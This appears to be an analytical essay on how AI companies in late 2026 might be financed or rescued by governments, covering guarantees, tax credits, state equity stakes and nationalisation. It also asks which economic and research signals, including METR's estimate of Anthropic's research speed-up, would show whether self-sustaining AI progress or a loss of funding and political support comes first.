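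A guarantee can be a large subsidy even if the government never has to pay. Horowitz, in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, cites a price of 1,314 basis points to insure CoreWeave's debt, or about $1.3 billion a year for every $10 billion of bonds. A free federal guarantee would give lenders the same protection, and the government would pay nothing unless CoreWeave defaulted. This makes guarantees tempting for a government that wants to help without asking for much money up front.

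Shortly before Friar's remark, OpenAI had asked for a different kind of help. It urged the administration to work with Congress to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, servers and grid equipment (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers*, 2025). If all $725 billion of the four companies' spending qualified, the credit would cost the Treasury $254 billion a year. Much of that spending would not qualify, but even if only half did, the credit would cost as much as a Manhattan Project. A tax credit does most for companies that are still building, so it would help Amazon more than a neocloud that could no longer borrow.

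Defence contracts are much smaller. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. At most, Anthropic's contract would cover about one day of its committed compute bill, which now comes to about $191 million a day.

The most valuable help so far may be legal. In November 2026 the Senate passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a permitting bill that then went to the House. In *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) call the bill a "covert bailout", law professor Cheryl Block's term for help through looser rules, tax relief or protection from competition instead of cash. They say it would write many of the industry's preferred energy policies into law. They also object that the Securities and Exchange Commission has signalled it will exempt some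 data-centre debt from important rules, which makes risky loans easier to package and sell.

Their article attacks the bill, and "bailout" exaggerates what a permitting law does when it gives AI companies no money. If lenders don't want data-centre debt, easier permits won't make them buy it. But waits for permits and power connections have probably delayed more construction than a shortage of loans has, so the bill could add more compute than a modest subsidy would.

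### The government as a shareholder

The Trump administration has been much more willing to take shares than to give guarantees. It holds stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Its total commitment was about $10 billion as of February 2026, enough to pay for about seven weeks of Anthropic's committed compute.

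Most of the money went to Intel, in which the government took a stake of about 10% for $8.9 billion. Intel was already expecting most of that sum. IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026) reports that $5.7 billion came from grants the government had awarded but not yet paid, and $3.2 billion from an existing programme called Secure Enclave.

The Intel deal also shows what terms a company in need might get. According to board materials in an unsealed lawsuit, a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Primack (2026) reports in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* that the board also heard that "rejection will have consequences". An AI company that had run out of investors would have even less room to bargain.

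Trump has since considered a government stake in Nvidia. On 23 November he told CNBC that he "would have loved" a stake but didn't want to be sued. Newspapers the next day quoted him as saying it was "probably not too late", and on 1 December Semafor quoted senior officials as saying his comments should be taken seriously. Nvidia doesn't need the money, so a stake would mainly give the government influence over the company and a reason to protect it.

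Proposals for the AI laboratories would instead move wealth from the companies to the government. Trump said in June that the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a plan for OpenAI to donate shares to a public wealth fund. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* adds that Sam Altman discussed giving the government 5% of OpenAI and wanted other leading AI companies to do the same. At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, that 5% would be worth $70 billion. OpenAI would get no cash for the shares, but the government could lose $70 billion if the company failed.

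### Rescue or nationalisation

So far the administration has played down the need for a rescue. In October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed the idea of "systemic" risk from the AI boom (Ruberry, 2026, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*). A week later, with some AI bonds yielding more than 10%, he said the Treasury was monitoring AI debt but did not see it as a problem. He described neoclouds as only a small part of the AI industry (董, *贝森特“安抚华尔街”*). Officials rarely announce a rescue in advance because doing so would encourage lenders to take more risks. These statements are therefore weak evidence of what the Treasury would do in a crisis.

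*Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* (Albergotti, 2025) argues that no technology company is too big to fail. A bank's failure can cause other banks to fail and their depositors to lose money, whereas customers of a failed AI company can switch to another one. But it is less clear that the damage from an AI company's failure would be contained now that AI companies and their suppliers finance one another. Horowitz cites an International Monetary Fund count of 14 such deals since 2023, with roughly $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt.

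If those debts threatened banks or insurers, the government would probably rescue the lenders first. That would keep existing data centres open, but it wouldn't necessarily pay for the further AI research a takeoff would need.

*Nationalisation* means that the state takes over a company or its work. Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024, in Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, that the national security establishment would get heavily involved in AI around 2026 or 2027. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that the state has to be involved because Chinese spies have "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier laboratory. The LessWrong essay *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* points to electricity, aerospace and the internet as industries that no Manhattan-style project took over. One reply is that those industries had no choke-point comparable to uranium enrichment,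 while AI depends on a small number of very large computing clusters. This dependence makes a takeover easier, but it doesn't give the government a reason to want one.

### Washington's position at the end of 2026

Aschenbrenner was right that security officials would become involved, but so far they mostly coordinate and advise. On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of AI companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. It supports independent auditors and safeguards against cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unintended behaviour by AI models. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

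At about the same time, he created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays a Bloomberg report, describes the group's 12 November meeting. The force advised federal agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months, to make companies more willing to report serious ones. A month earlier, it had warned developers of unspecified consequences if they didn't report and fix incidents.

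In September, Bessent promised that the government would not be a "liability shield" for AI laboratories and said they could slow down any time they wanted (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). Within eight weeks, the government had moved in the industry's favour. The November advice is still narrower than the shield he refused, since it covers only cyber incidents and expires unless officials extend it.

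Trump has refused to slow AI down and says the only guardrail it needs is a strong and smart president. His refusal protects companies from federal limits while he is in office. But neither the accord nor the force has money to train models. The Federal Trade Commission, whose chair belongs to the force, is also investigating some of the companies that signed the accord.

### China and the Gulf states

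China's government finances its technology industry more directly. Reuters reported in May 2024 that China's third state chip fund had 344 billion yuan in capital, or about $47.5 billion. That is less than 7% of what the four American companies plan to spend in 2026, and the fund will invest it over many years. Local governments and state-owned banks also support the industry, so China spends more than this fund, but several more funds of that size would still fall well short of American private investment.

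Chinese companies could probably keep going if American ones lost their funding. In the example of a two-year halt in chip purchases, American research fell 14 to 22 months behind schedule. That delay is longer than Amodei's estimate of the American lead, so Chinese developers that stayed on schedule would overtake American ones. But Chinese developers might fall behind schedule too, because finding the next improvement first is harder than following a leader, and because a crash could spread to Chinese investors.

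They would also need chips. Under a January 2026 rule, the US government can approve sales of some AI chips to China case by case in return for a share of the proceeds, which Mint estimates at 15 to 20%. If American demand collapsed, Nvidia would have chips to spare and the Treasury would earn money when China bought them. Washington would have to choose between helping Nvidia by allowing those sales and holding back China, whose progress was its main reason for supporting Nvidia.

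The two governments are also talking. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the US announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, as Axios reported. If the talks led to a credible agreement to slow down, that agreement would weaken the best argument either government has for funding a takeoff.

American companies could instead turn to the Gulf states, whose sovereign wealth funds are large but finite, although Computer Weekly's *What happens if Silicon Valley's AI investment bubble bursts?* calls them "bottomless". A $1 trillion fund that sold everything it owned could fund the four companies' spending at its 2026 rate for less than 17 months, but it could cover OpenAI's assumed losses for about 15 years. The Gulf is therefore a realistic source of money for a single laboratory, as long as Washington allowed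 a foreign government that much influence over it.

### Congress, voters and fear of a rival

The administration took its stakes in private companies without asking Congress, largely by using money Congress had already approved for other purposes. It could hardly find $125 billion a year that way. Democrats will control both houses from January, and Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, told CBS News that he expects them to investigate the existing stakes.

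Public money for AI companies has opponents in both parties. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded that the White House disclose any plans to "prop up" AI companies. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment*, urge Democrats to build a lasting majority by refusing to bail out the industry. Horowitz, a conservative, compares an AI rescue to the bank bailouts that helped create the Tea Party movement. He says competition with China can't be a "blank check" for companies that borrowed too much.

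The first cost estimate for the Manhattan Project was about $148 million, but the project cost $2.2 billion. The Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking about it, and in February 1944 congressional leaders agreed to fund it while knowing almost nothing about the work. An AI project that used more electricity than New York City would be much harder to hide, although the government could keep the models themselves secret.

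State control could also slow the research. Officials would have to settle who owned the chips, move the work to secure sites and vet the staff, many of whom are not American citizens. Pooling the chips gains about a year, so a transfer that delayed research by more than that would set the leading project back overall.

But fear of a rival has overcome objections like these before. American scientists urged the government to speed up atomic research because they thought Germany might be building a bomb. Congress agreed to fund Apollo in 1961, after the Soviet Union put the first human in space. Fear of a financial collapse can move governments even faster. In 2008 the House of Representatives rejected a $700 billion bank rescue, share prices plunged, and the House approved a revised version four days later.

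The energy crises of the 1970s are a less encouraging precedent for AI companies. President Carter called the effort to solve them the "moral equivalent of war", but federal spending on energy technology peaked at only 0.1% of output. The government set up the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to support large projects that private companies considered too risky, then closed it in 1986 after oil prices fell and the Reagan administration withdrew its support. The Congressional Research Service points out that the government was the customer for the bomb and the Moon landing, whereas energy technology had to sell in an ordinary market.

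AI has both kinds of customer, so the size of any public programme would probably depend on why investors had left. If they left because AI wasn't earning enough, Congress would see a failing business and, judging by the energy programme, would spend little and lose interest. If they left while AI was visibly close to automating its own research and China was catching up, a president could present it as a weapon the country had to keep. The second case is much more likely to produce budgets on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and the project would also need them for less time.

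## What the cases share, and which signs tell the two outcomes apart

A president deciding whether to fund AI research after a crash would want to know how close the research had come to automating itself, and lenders and investors would like to know that now. Nobody can observe the threshold directly, so they have to infer how close it is from other signs. Most of the signs that reach the news are about money and political support.

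### How the kinds of support compare

An AI project needs several kinds of support, which differ in how quickly they can disappear and who could replace them.

| Support at risk | How fast it can go | Who could replace it | What compute growth would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' spending | With little or no notice, for most of Anthropic's revenue | Investors, for a few years | The money for the next round of chips |
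| Investors' money for AI developers | Days, if a share sale or funding round fails | Customers, suppliers, Gulf funds or a government | Little at Anthropic before about 2029, much more at OpenAI |
| Loans for data centres | Weeks for new loans; existing loans mostly stay in place | Hyperscalers, chipmakers, customers who pay in advance | Part of the capacity due one to two years later |
| Local and state permission | A day for a governor's order, months for a law | Friendlier states, federal land, other countries | About a month, if a freeze held up half of Texas's new capacity |
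| Federal permission | Slowly, while the president can veto new limits | Nobody in the United States | Possibly all American growth |
| The companies' own willingness to continue | At once | Rivals that keep going | Very little, because the chips stay in use |

Lenders, voters and governors mostly control whether new compute gets built. If they withdrew their support in early 2027, AI companies would still have a year or two of growth to reach the threshold, much as British railways kept opening lines after their share prices fell.

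Several kinds of support can fail together, though. The midterm results, for example, hurt both AI shares and the prospects for permits. If more kinds failed at once, the replacements in the table would be much harder to find.

The evidence conflicts most about money. Anthropic has enough cash to keep expanding for almost three years even if its revenue doesn't grow, while bond investors see a substantial risk that CoreWeave will default. Both can be true, because lenders have become selective. *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that four companies raised $50 billion and another €15 billion for AI infrastructure between 29 October and 5 November.

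It is also unclear whether growing capability protects support, as it does in *AI 2027*, or erodes it through incidents like the Hugging Face attack. So far, revenue from capability has affected support more than such incidents have.

Nor do researchers agree on whether a company could reach the threshold with a fixed supply of chips.

### How much faster Anthropic was moving by October 2026

One disagreement narrowed in November, when METR published an outside estimate of how fast Anthropic was developing AI. Anthropic had let METR's researchers examine internal data and interview staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

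METR used Anthropic's own index of benchmark results to measure how fast progress has been since October 2025. It was 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026). METR concluded that growth in compute did not explain the increase and attributed about 80% of it to Anthropic's use of AI in its research.

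This large speed-up doesn't mean that progress had become self-sustaining, since Anthropic was still adding chips. The figures imply a fairly weak loop. If AI accounted for 80% of the increase in pace from 1 to 1.9, the pace without it would have been about 1.18, so AI made development about 1.6 times as fast (1.9 ÷ 1.18).

By October 2026 Anthropic's best models were almost certainly at least 16 index points better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where Cunningham and colleagues' calculation starts. A 1.6-fold gain over 16 points averages about 3% a point, compared with the model's threshold of 15%. The true figure could be higher, because extra research effort may not raise the pace in proportion. If doubling the effort raised the pace only 1.4-fold, the gain would be about 6% a point, or 9% at the top of METR's interval. The gain per point may also have risen recently, which the average would hide.

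METR's estimate fits Anthropic's statement in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In informal Slack polls in October, some employees gave far higher figures, saying the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster.

The estimate may exaggerate the improvement, because Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than usual. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. He also said METR thought the pace could increase further by default, although AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

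Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey from August 2025 on whether growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. The median expert put the chance at 20%, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) put it at 8%. Fourteen months later, Anthropic was about halfway to a tripling, if its index is a fair guide to effective compute.

### Four possible outcomes

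If the threshold comes first, AI research becomes self-sustaining while investors and governments still support it. A later crash would do less damage, but a shortage of chips could still slow progress. Burtsev compares the compute available when software reaches human level with the compute needed to run it. In his example, a supply of eight times the requirement never causes a delay. A supply of twice the requirement causes a shortage between human-level AI and superintelligence, and a supply of three quarters of the requirement delays both human-level AI and superintelligence. A company could therefore pass the threshold in 2029 but have too few data centres because lenders refused to fund them in 2027.

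If support runs out first and nobody replaces it, research falls a year or two behind after a short crash, and much further behind if investors stay away for a decade.

A rich company or a state could also carry on after other backers had left. The autumn's bond prices suggest this is more likely than a general halt, because lenders still trusted the richest companies. But even rich companies would have to slow down without lenders. Amazon's operations brought in $42.4 billion in the third quarter, and it spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment. To fund that spending from operating cash flow alone, it would have to cut it by about 45%. A government might pay for one project, but probably only if AI seemed close to automating its own research.

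There could also be neither outcome this decade. Revenue could grow fast enough to cover costs while limited chip production and harder research problems keep the self-improvement loop below the threshold. AI could still become very useful. In one of Burtsev's illustrative scenarios, progress never becomes self-amplifying, but AI's contribution to research shortens the time to human-level AI from 24 years to about 21.

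These outcomes can follow one another. A growth spurt might bring AI close to automating research and then fade, which would disappoint investors and start the crash.

### What to watch, and how each sign can mislead

The table gives the latest values available in early December 2026. The figures for payments due to Anthropic's suppliers come from its 10 November filing, as reported in Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The bond spreads come from CNA's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth*.

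| Sign | Favours threshold first | Favours loss of support first | Latest value | Who publishes it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research productivity per index point | Above about 15% | Well below 15% and no longer rising | About 9% at most, on average | Cunningham and colleagues, from staff surveys | People overrate their own gains |
| Pace of progress at constant compute | Holds steady or rises | Falls once compute stops growing | None; 1.9 times the earlier pace at Anthropic with compute still growing | METR | The index covers tasks that are easy to check |
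| Share of research that AI leads | Keeps rising and includes choosing goals | Stalls | 26% in August | Anthropic | Its own models do the rating, and share isn't speed |
| Anthropic's revenue against its commitments | Revenue grows by more than 15% a quarter | Growth stays below 15% | $68 billion a year, with $70.7 billion due by September 2027 | Anthropic | The commitments leave out some large chip deals |
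| Spreads by type of borrower | Only the weakest borrowers pay much more | The richest borrowers pay much more too | Up 557 basis points for CoreWeave, 118 for data-centre projects, 15 for the four richest companies | Reuters | Lenders may trust a company that has stopped building |
| Cloud companies' spending plans for 2027 | About $935 billion or more | Below about $730 billion | Due in late January | The companies | Dearer chips also raise spending |
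| Cancelled data centres | Cancellations level off | Developers abandon half-built sites | Over $260 billion in 2026 | Trackers of local opposition | Some projects would never have been built |
| Polls | Few people vote on the issue | Many more do | 76% oppose a local data centre; 23% call the issue crucial to their vote | NBC News | Wording and samples differ between polls |
| Laws and freezes | Short, and in few states | Several large states, lasting into 2029 | Eight weeks in Texas, with another freeze promised for January | State governments | Approved projects usually continue |
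| Length of safety pauses | Days or weeks | Many months, or a court order | 11 days at OpenAI, at least six weeks at Anthropic | The companies | Other research continues, and outsiders can't check |

Revenue, bond spreads, permits and polls show only whether money and political support are lasting. Good readings on all four would mean that the threshold is still possible, but not that it is closer. They would be equally consistent with neither outcome happening this decade.

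Some figures also depend heavily on how they are presented. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* compares the third quarter with the same quarter a year earlier. Growth from one quarter to the next had slowed sharply, and that is a better guide to whether Anthropic can pay its bills in 2028. Bond spreads also don't reflect all of the risk. Moltzen cites a Federal Reserve count of more than $3 trillion in leases and guarantees that don't appear as debt on the companies' balance sheets.

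### Which signs tell the outcomes apart

A sign is informative only if it is more likely under one outcome than under the other. Suppose someone gives threshold first a 30% chance and, to keep things simple, gives loss of support first the other 70%. They expect METR to repeat its review in late 2027. They think METR has a 60% chance of finding that the pace has doubled again if the threshold is coming first, but only a 20% chance if support will run out first. If METR does find this, their belief in threshold first should become

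(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.18 ÷ 0.32 = 56%.

If METR finds no such doubling, the same calculation lowers the belief from 30% to 18%.

Benchmark scores are much less useful because they rise under both outcomes. If higher scores next year are 95% likely when the threshold comes first and 90% likely when support runs out first, seeing them raises the 30% belief that the threshold comes first to only 31%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) proposes tracking the share of research-engineering tasks that AI agents complete on tests such as RE-Bench. That would standardise the evidence, but the share would probably also rise under both outcomes.

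Progress that continued at its old pace while compute stayed flat would be far stronger evidence. It might be unlikely under either outcome, but the strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two probabilities. If it had a 30% chance of happening when the threshold comes first and a 3% chance when support runs out first, seeing it would raise a 30% belief that the threshold comes first to 81%.

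AI companies rarely stop adding compute while they can still afford more, so the clearest test may come only after support has gone. A company could run a smaller test earlier by freezing one research team's compute for six months and comparing its progress with that of other teams. Outsiders could also track how much compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance, one of the fourteen measures Chan and colleagues proposed. If that amount began falling sixfold a year instead of threefold while research compute barely grew, the self-improvement loop would probably be getting much stronger.

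Other signs are ambiguous. Chan and colleagues suggest that a falling number of human researchers could indicate automation, but a company running out of money also lays off researchers. Compute's share of research spending would rise in both cases. Telling them apart would require checking whether the company's progress continued at the same pace after the researchers left. A long safety pause could mean either that a model has become dangerously capable or that the company has lost the confidence of its staff and customers.

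Treating signs that share a source as independent exaggerates the evidence. Two independent signs as strong as the one in the example would raise the 30% belief to 79%. But Anthropic's index of automated research and METR's estimate both rely on Anthropic's internal data, so together they are weaker evidence than two independent measurements would be.

### Measurements the companies have not published

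Cunningham and colleagues list the most helpful data that companies could share. Some of it has since appeared in Anthropic's filings, but the numbers that matter most for the threshold are still missing.

| Measurement | What it would help to settle | What was public in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of models since 2024 | How fast algorithms are improving | Outside estimates, from 2.5-fold to 10-fold a year |
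| Spending on compute that runs AI researchers | How much of the research effort is AI labour | No amounts; OpenAI has published only a growth rate |
| Spending on experiments, by field and over time | Whether experiments limit progress | Anthropic's total for research compute, without this detail |
| Research staff by role and seniority | How fast human research effort is growing | Mostly total headcounts |
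| Research spending, with an index of input prices | How fast total research effort is growing | Some spending figures, but no price index |
| A randomised trial of what a better model adds to research | Research productivity per index point | Nothing |
| Trials that give teams more people or more compute | Whether researchers can replace compute | Nothing from the companies, not even a survey of managers |
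| AI's results on real training problems | Whether AI can do research without people | METR's conclusions, with most of the best evidence removed |
| Revenue over time | Whether customers can pay for growth | Quarterly figures for Anthropic, press reports for OpenAI |
| How the cost of raising money changes as models improve | Whether better AI keeps investors interested | Nothing |

OpenAI disclosed a growth rate without a starting level, which is too little to tell how close it is to the threshold. The company reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That could mean a rise from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. By Cunningham and colleagues' more sceptical method, AI researchers would have to take up more than half of all research spending to reach the threshold.

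The last measurement in the table bears most directly on which outcome comes first. If better models reliably made it cheaper to raise money, each advance would give a company more time before its money ran out, but if investors stopped responding to better models, a company could improve its AI every quarter and still run out of money. In the autumn of 2026, AI debt and shares fell while the companies reported faster research. This is only a hint that investors had stopped responding, because changing interest rates and elections could also explain the fall.

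Chan and colleagues think companies could track headcount, the distribution of compute and capital's share of spending fairly easily. To protect trade secrets, they suggest that companies report some of this data confidentially to governments, which could publish industry-wide totals. McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would release an analysis of its own speed within weeks. The analysis would be more useful if it included research compute and spending on AI labour.

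### Why bad news about support arrives first

Support can disappear quickly and in public. Anyone could follow from day to day as the yield on bonds that CoreWeave sold in June rose from under 10% to about 15% by mid-October (EconoTimes, *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny*, 2026).

Self-sustaining acceleration could begin long before anyone noticed. The lower end of METR's interval is about a fifth below its central estimate, so METR might miss an increase in pace of less than about 27%. Suppose a laboratory's algorithms are improving threefold a year when it crosses the threshold. The pace would then rise by 27% in about five months if the total elasticity in Cunningham and colleagues' model is 1.5, or in nearly two years if it is 1.1.

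Publication adds to the delay. METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and released its results a week later, so a change in late August might not have affected the findings much.

During 2027, people who follow the news will probably hear about each failed bond sale and refused permit within days, but they may wait a year or more for good evidence about the threshold. If they simply count the signs, they will become too confident that support will run out first.
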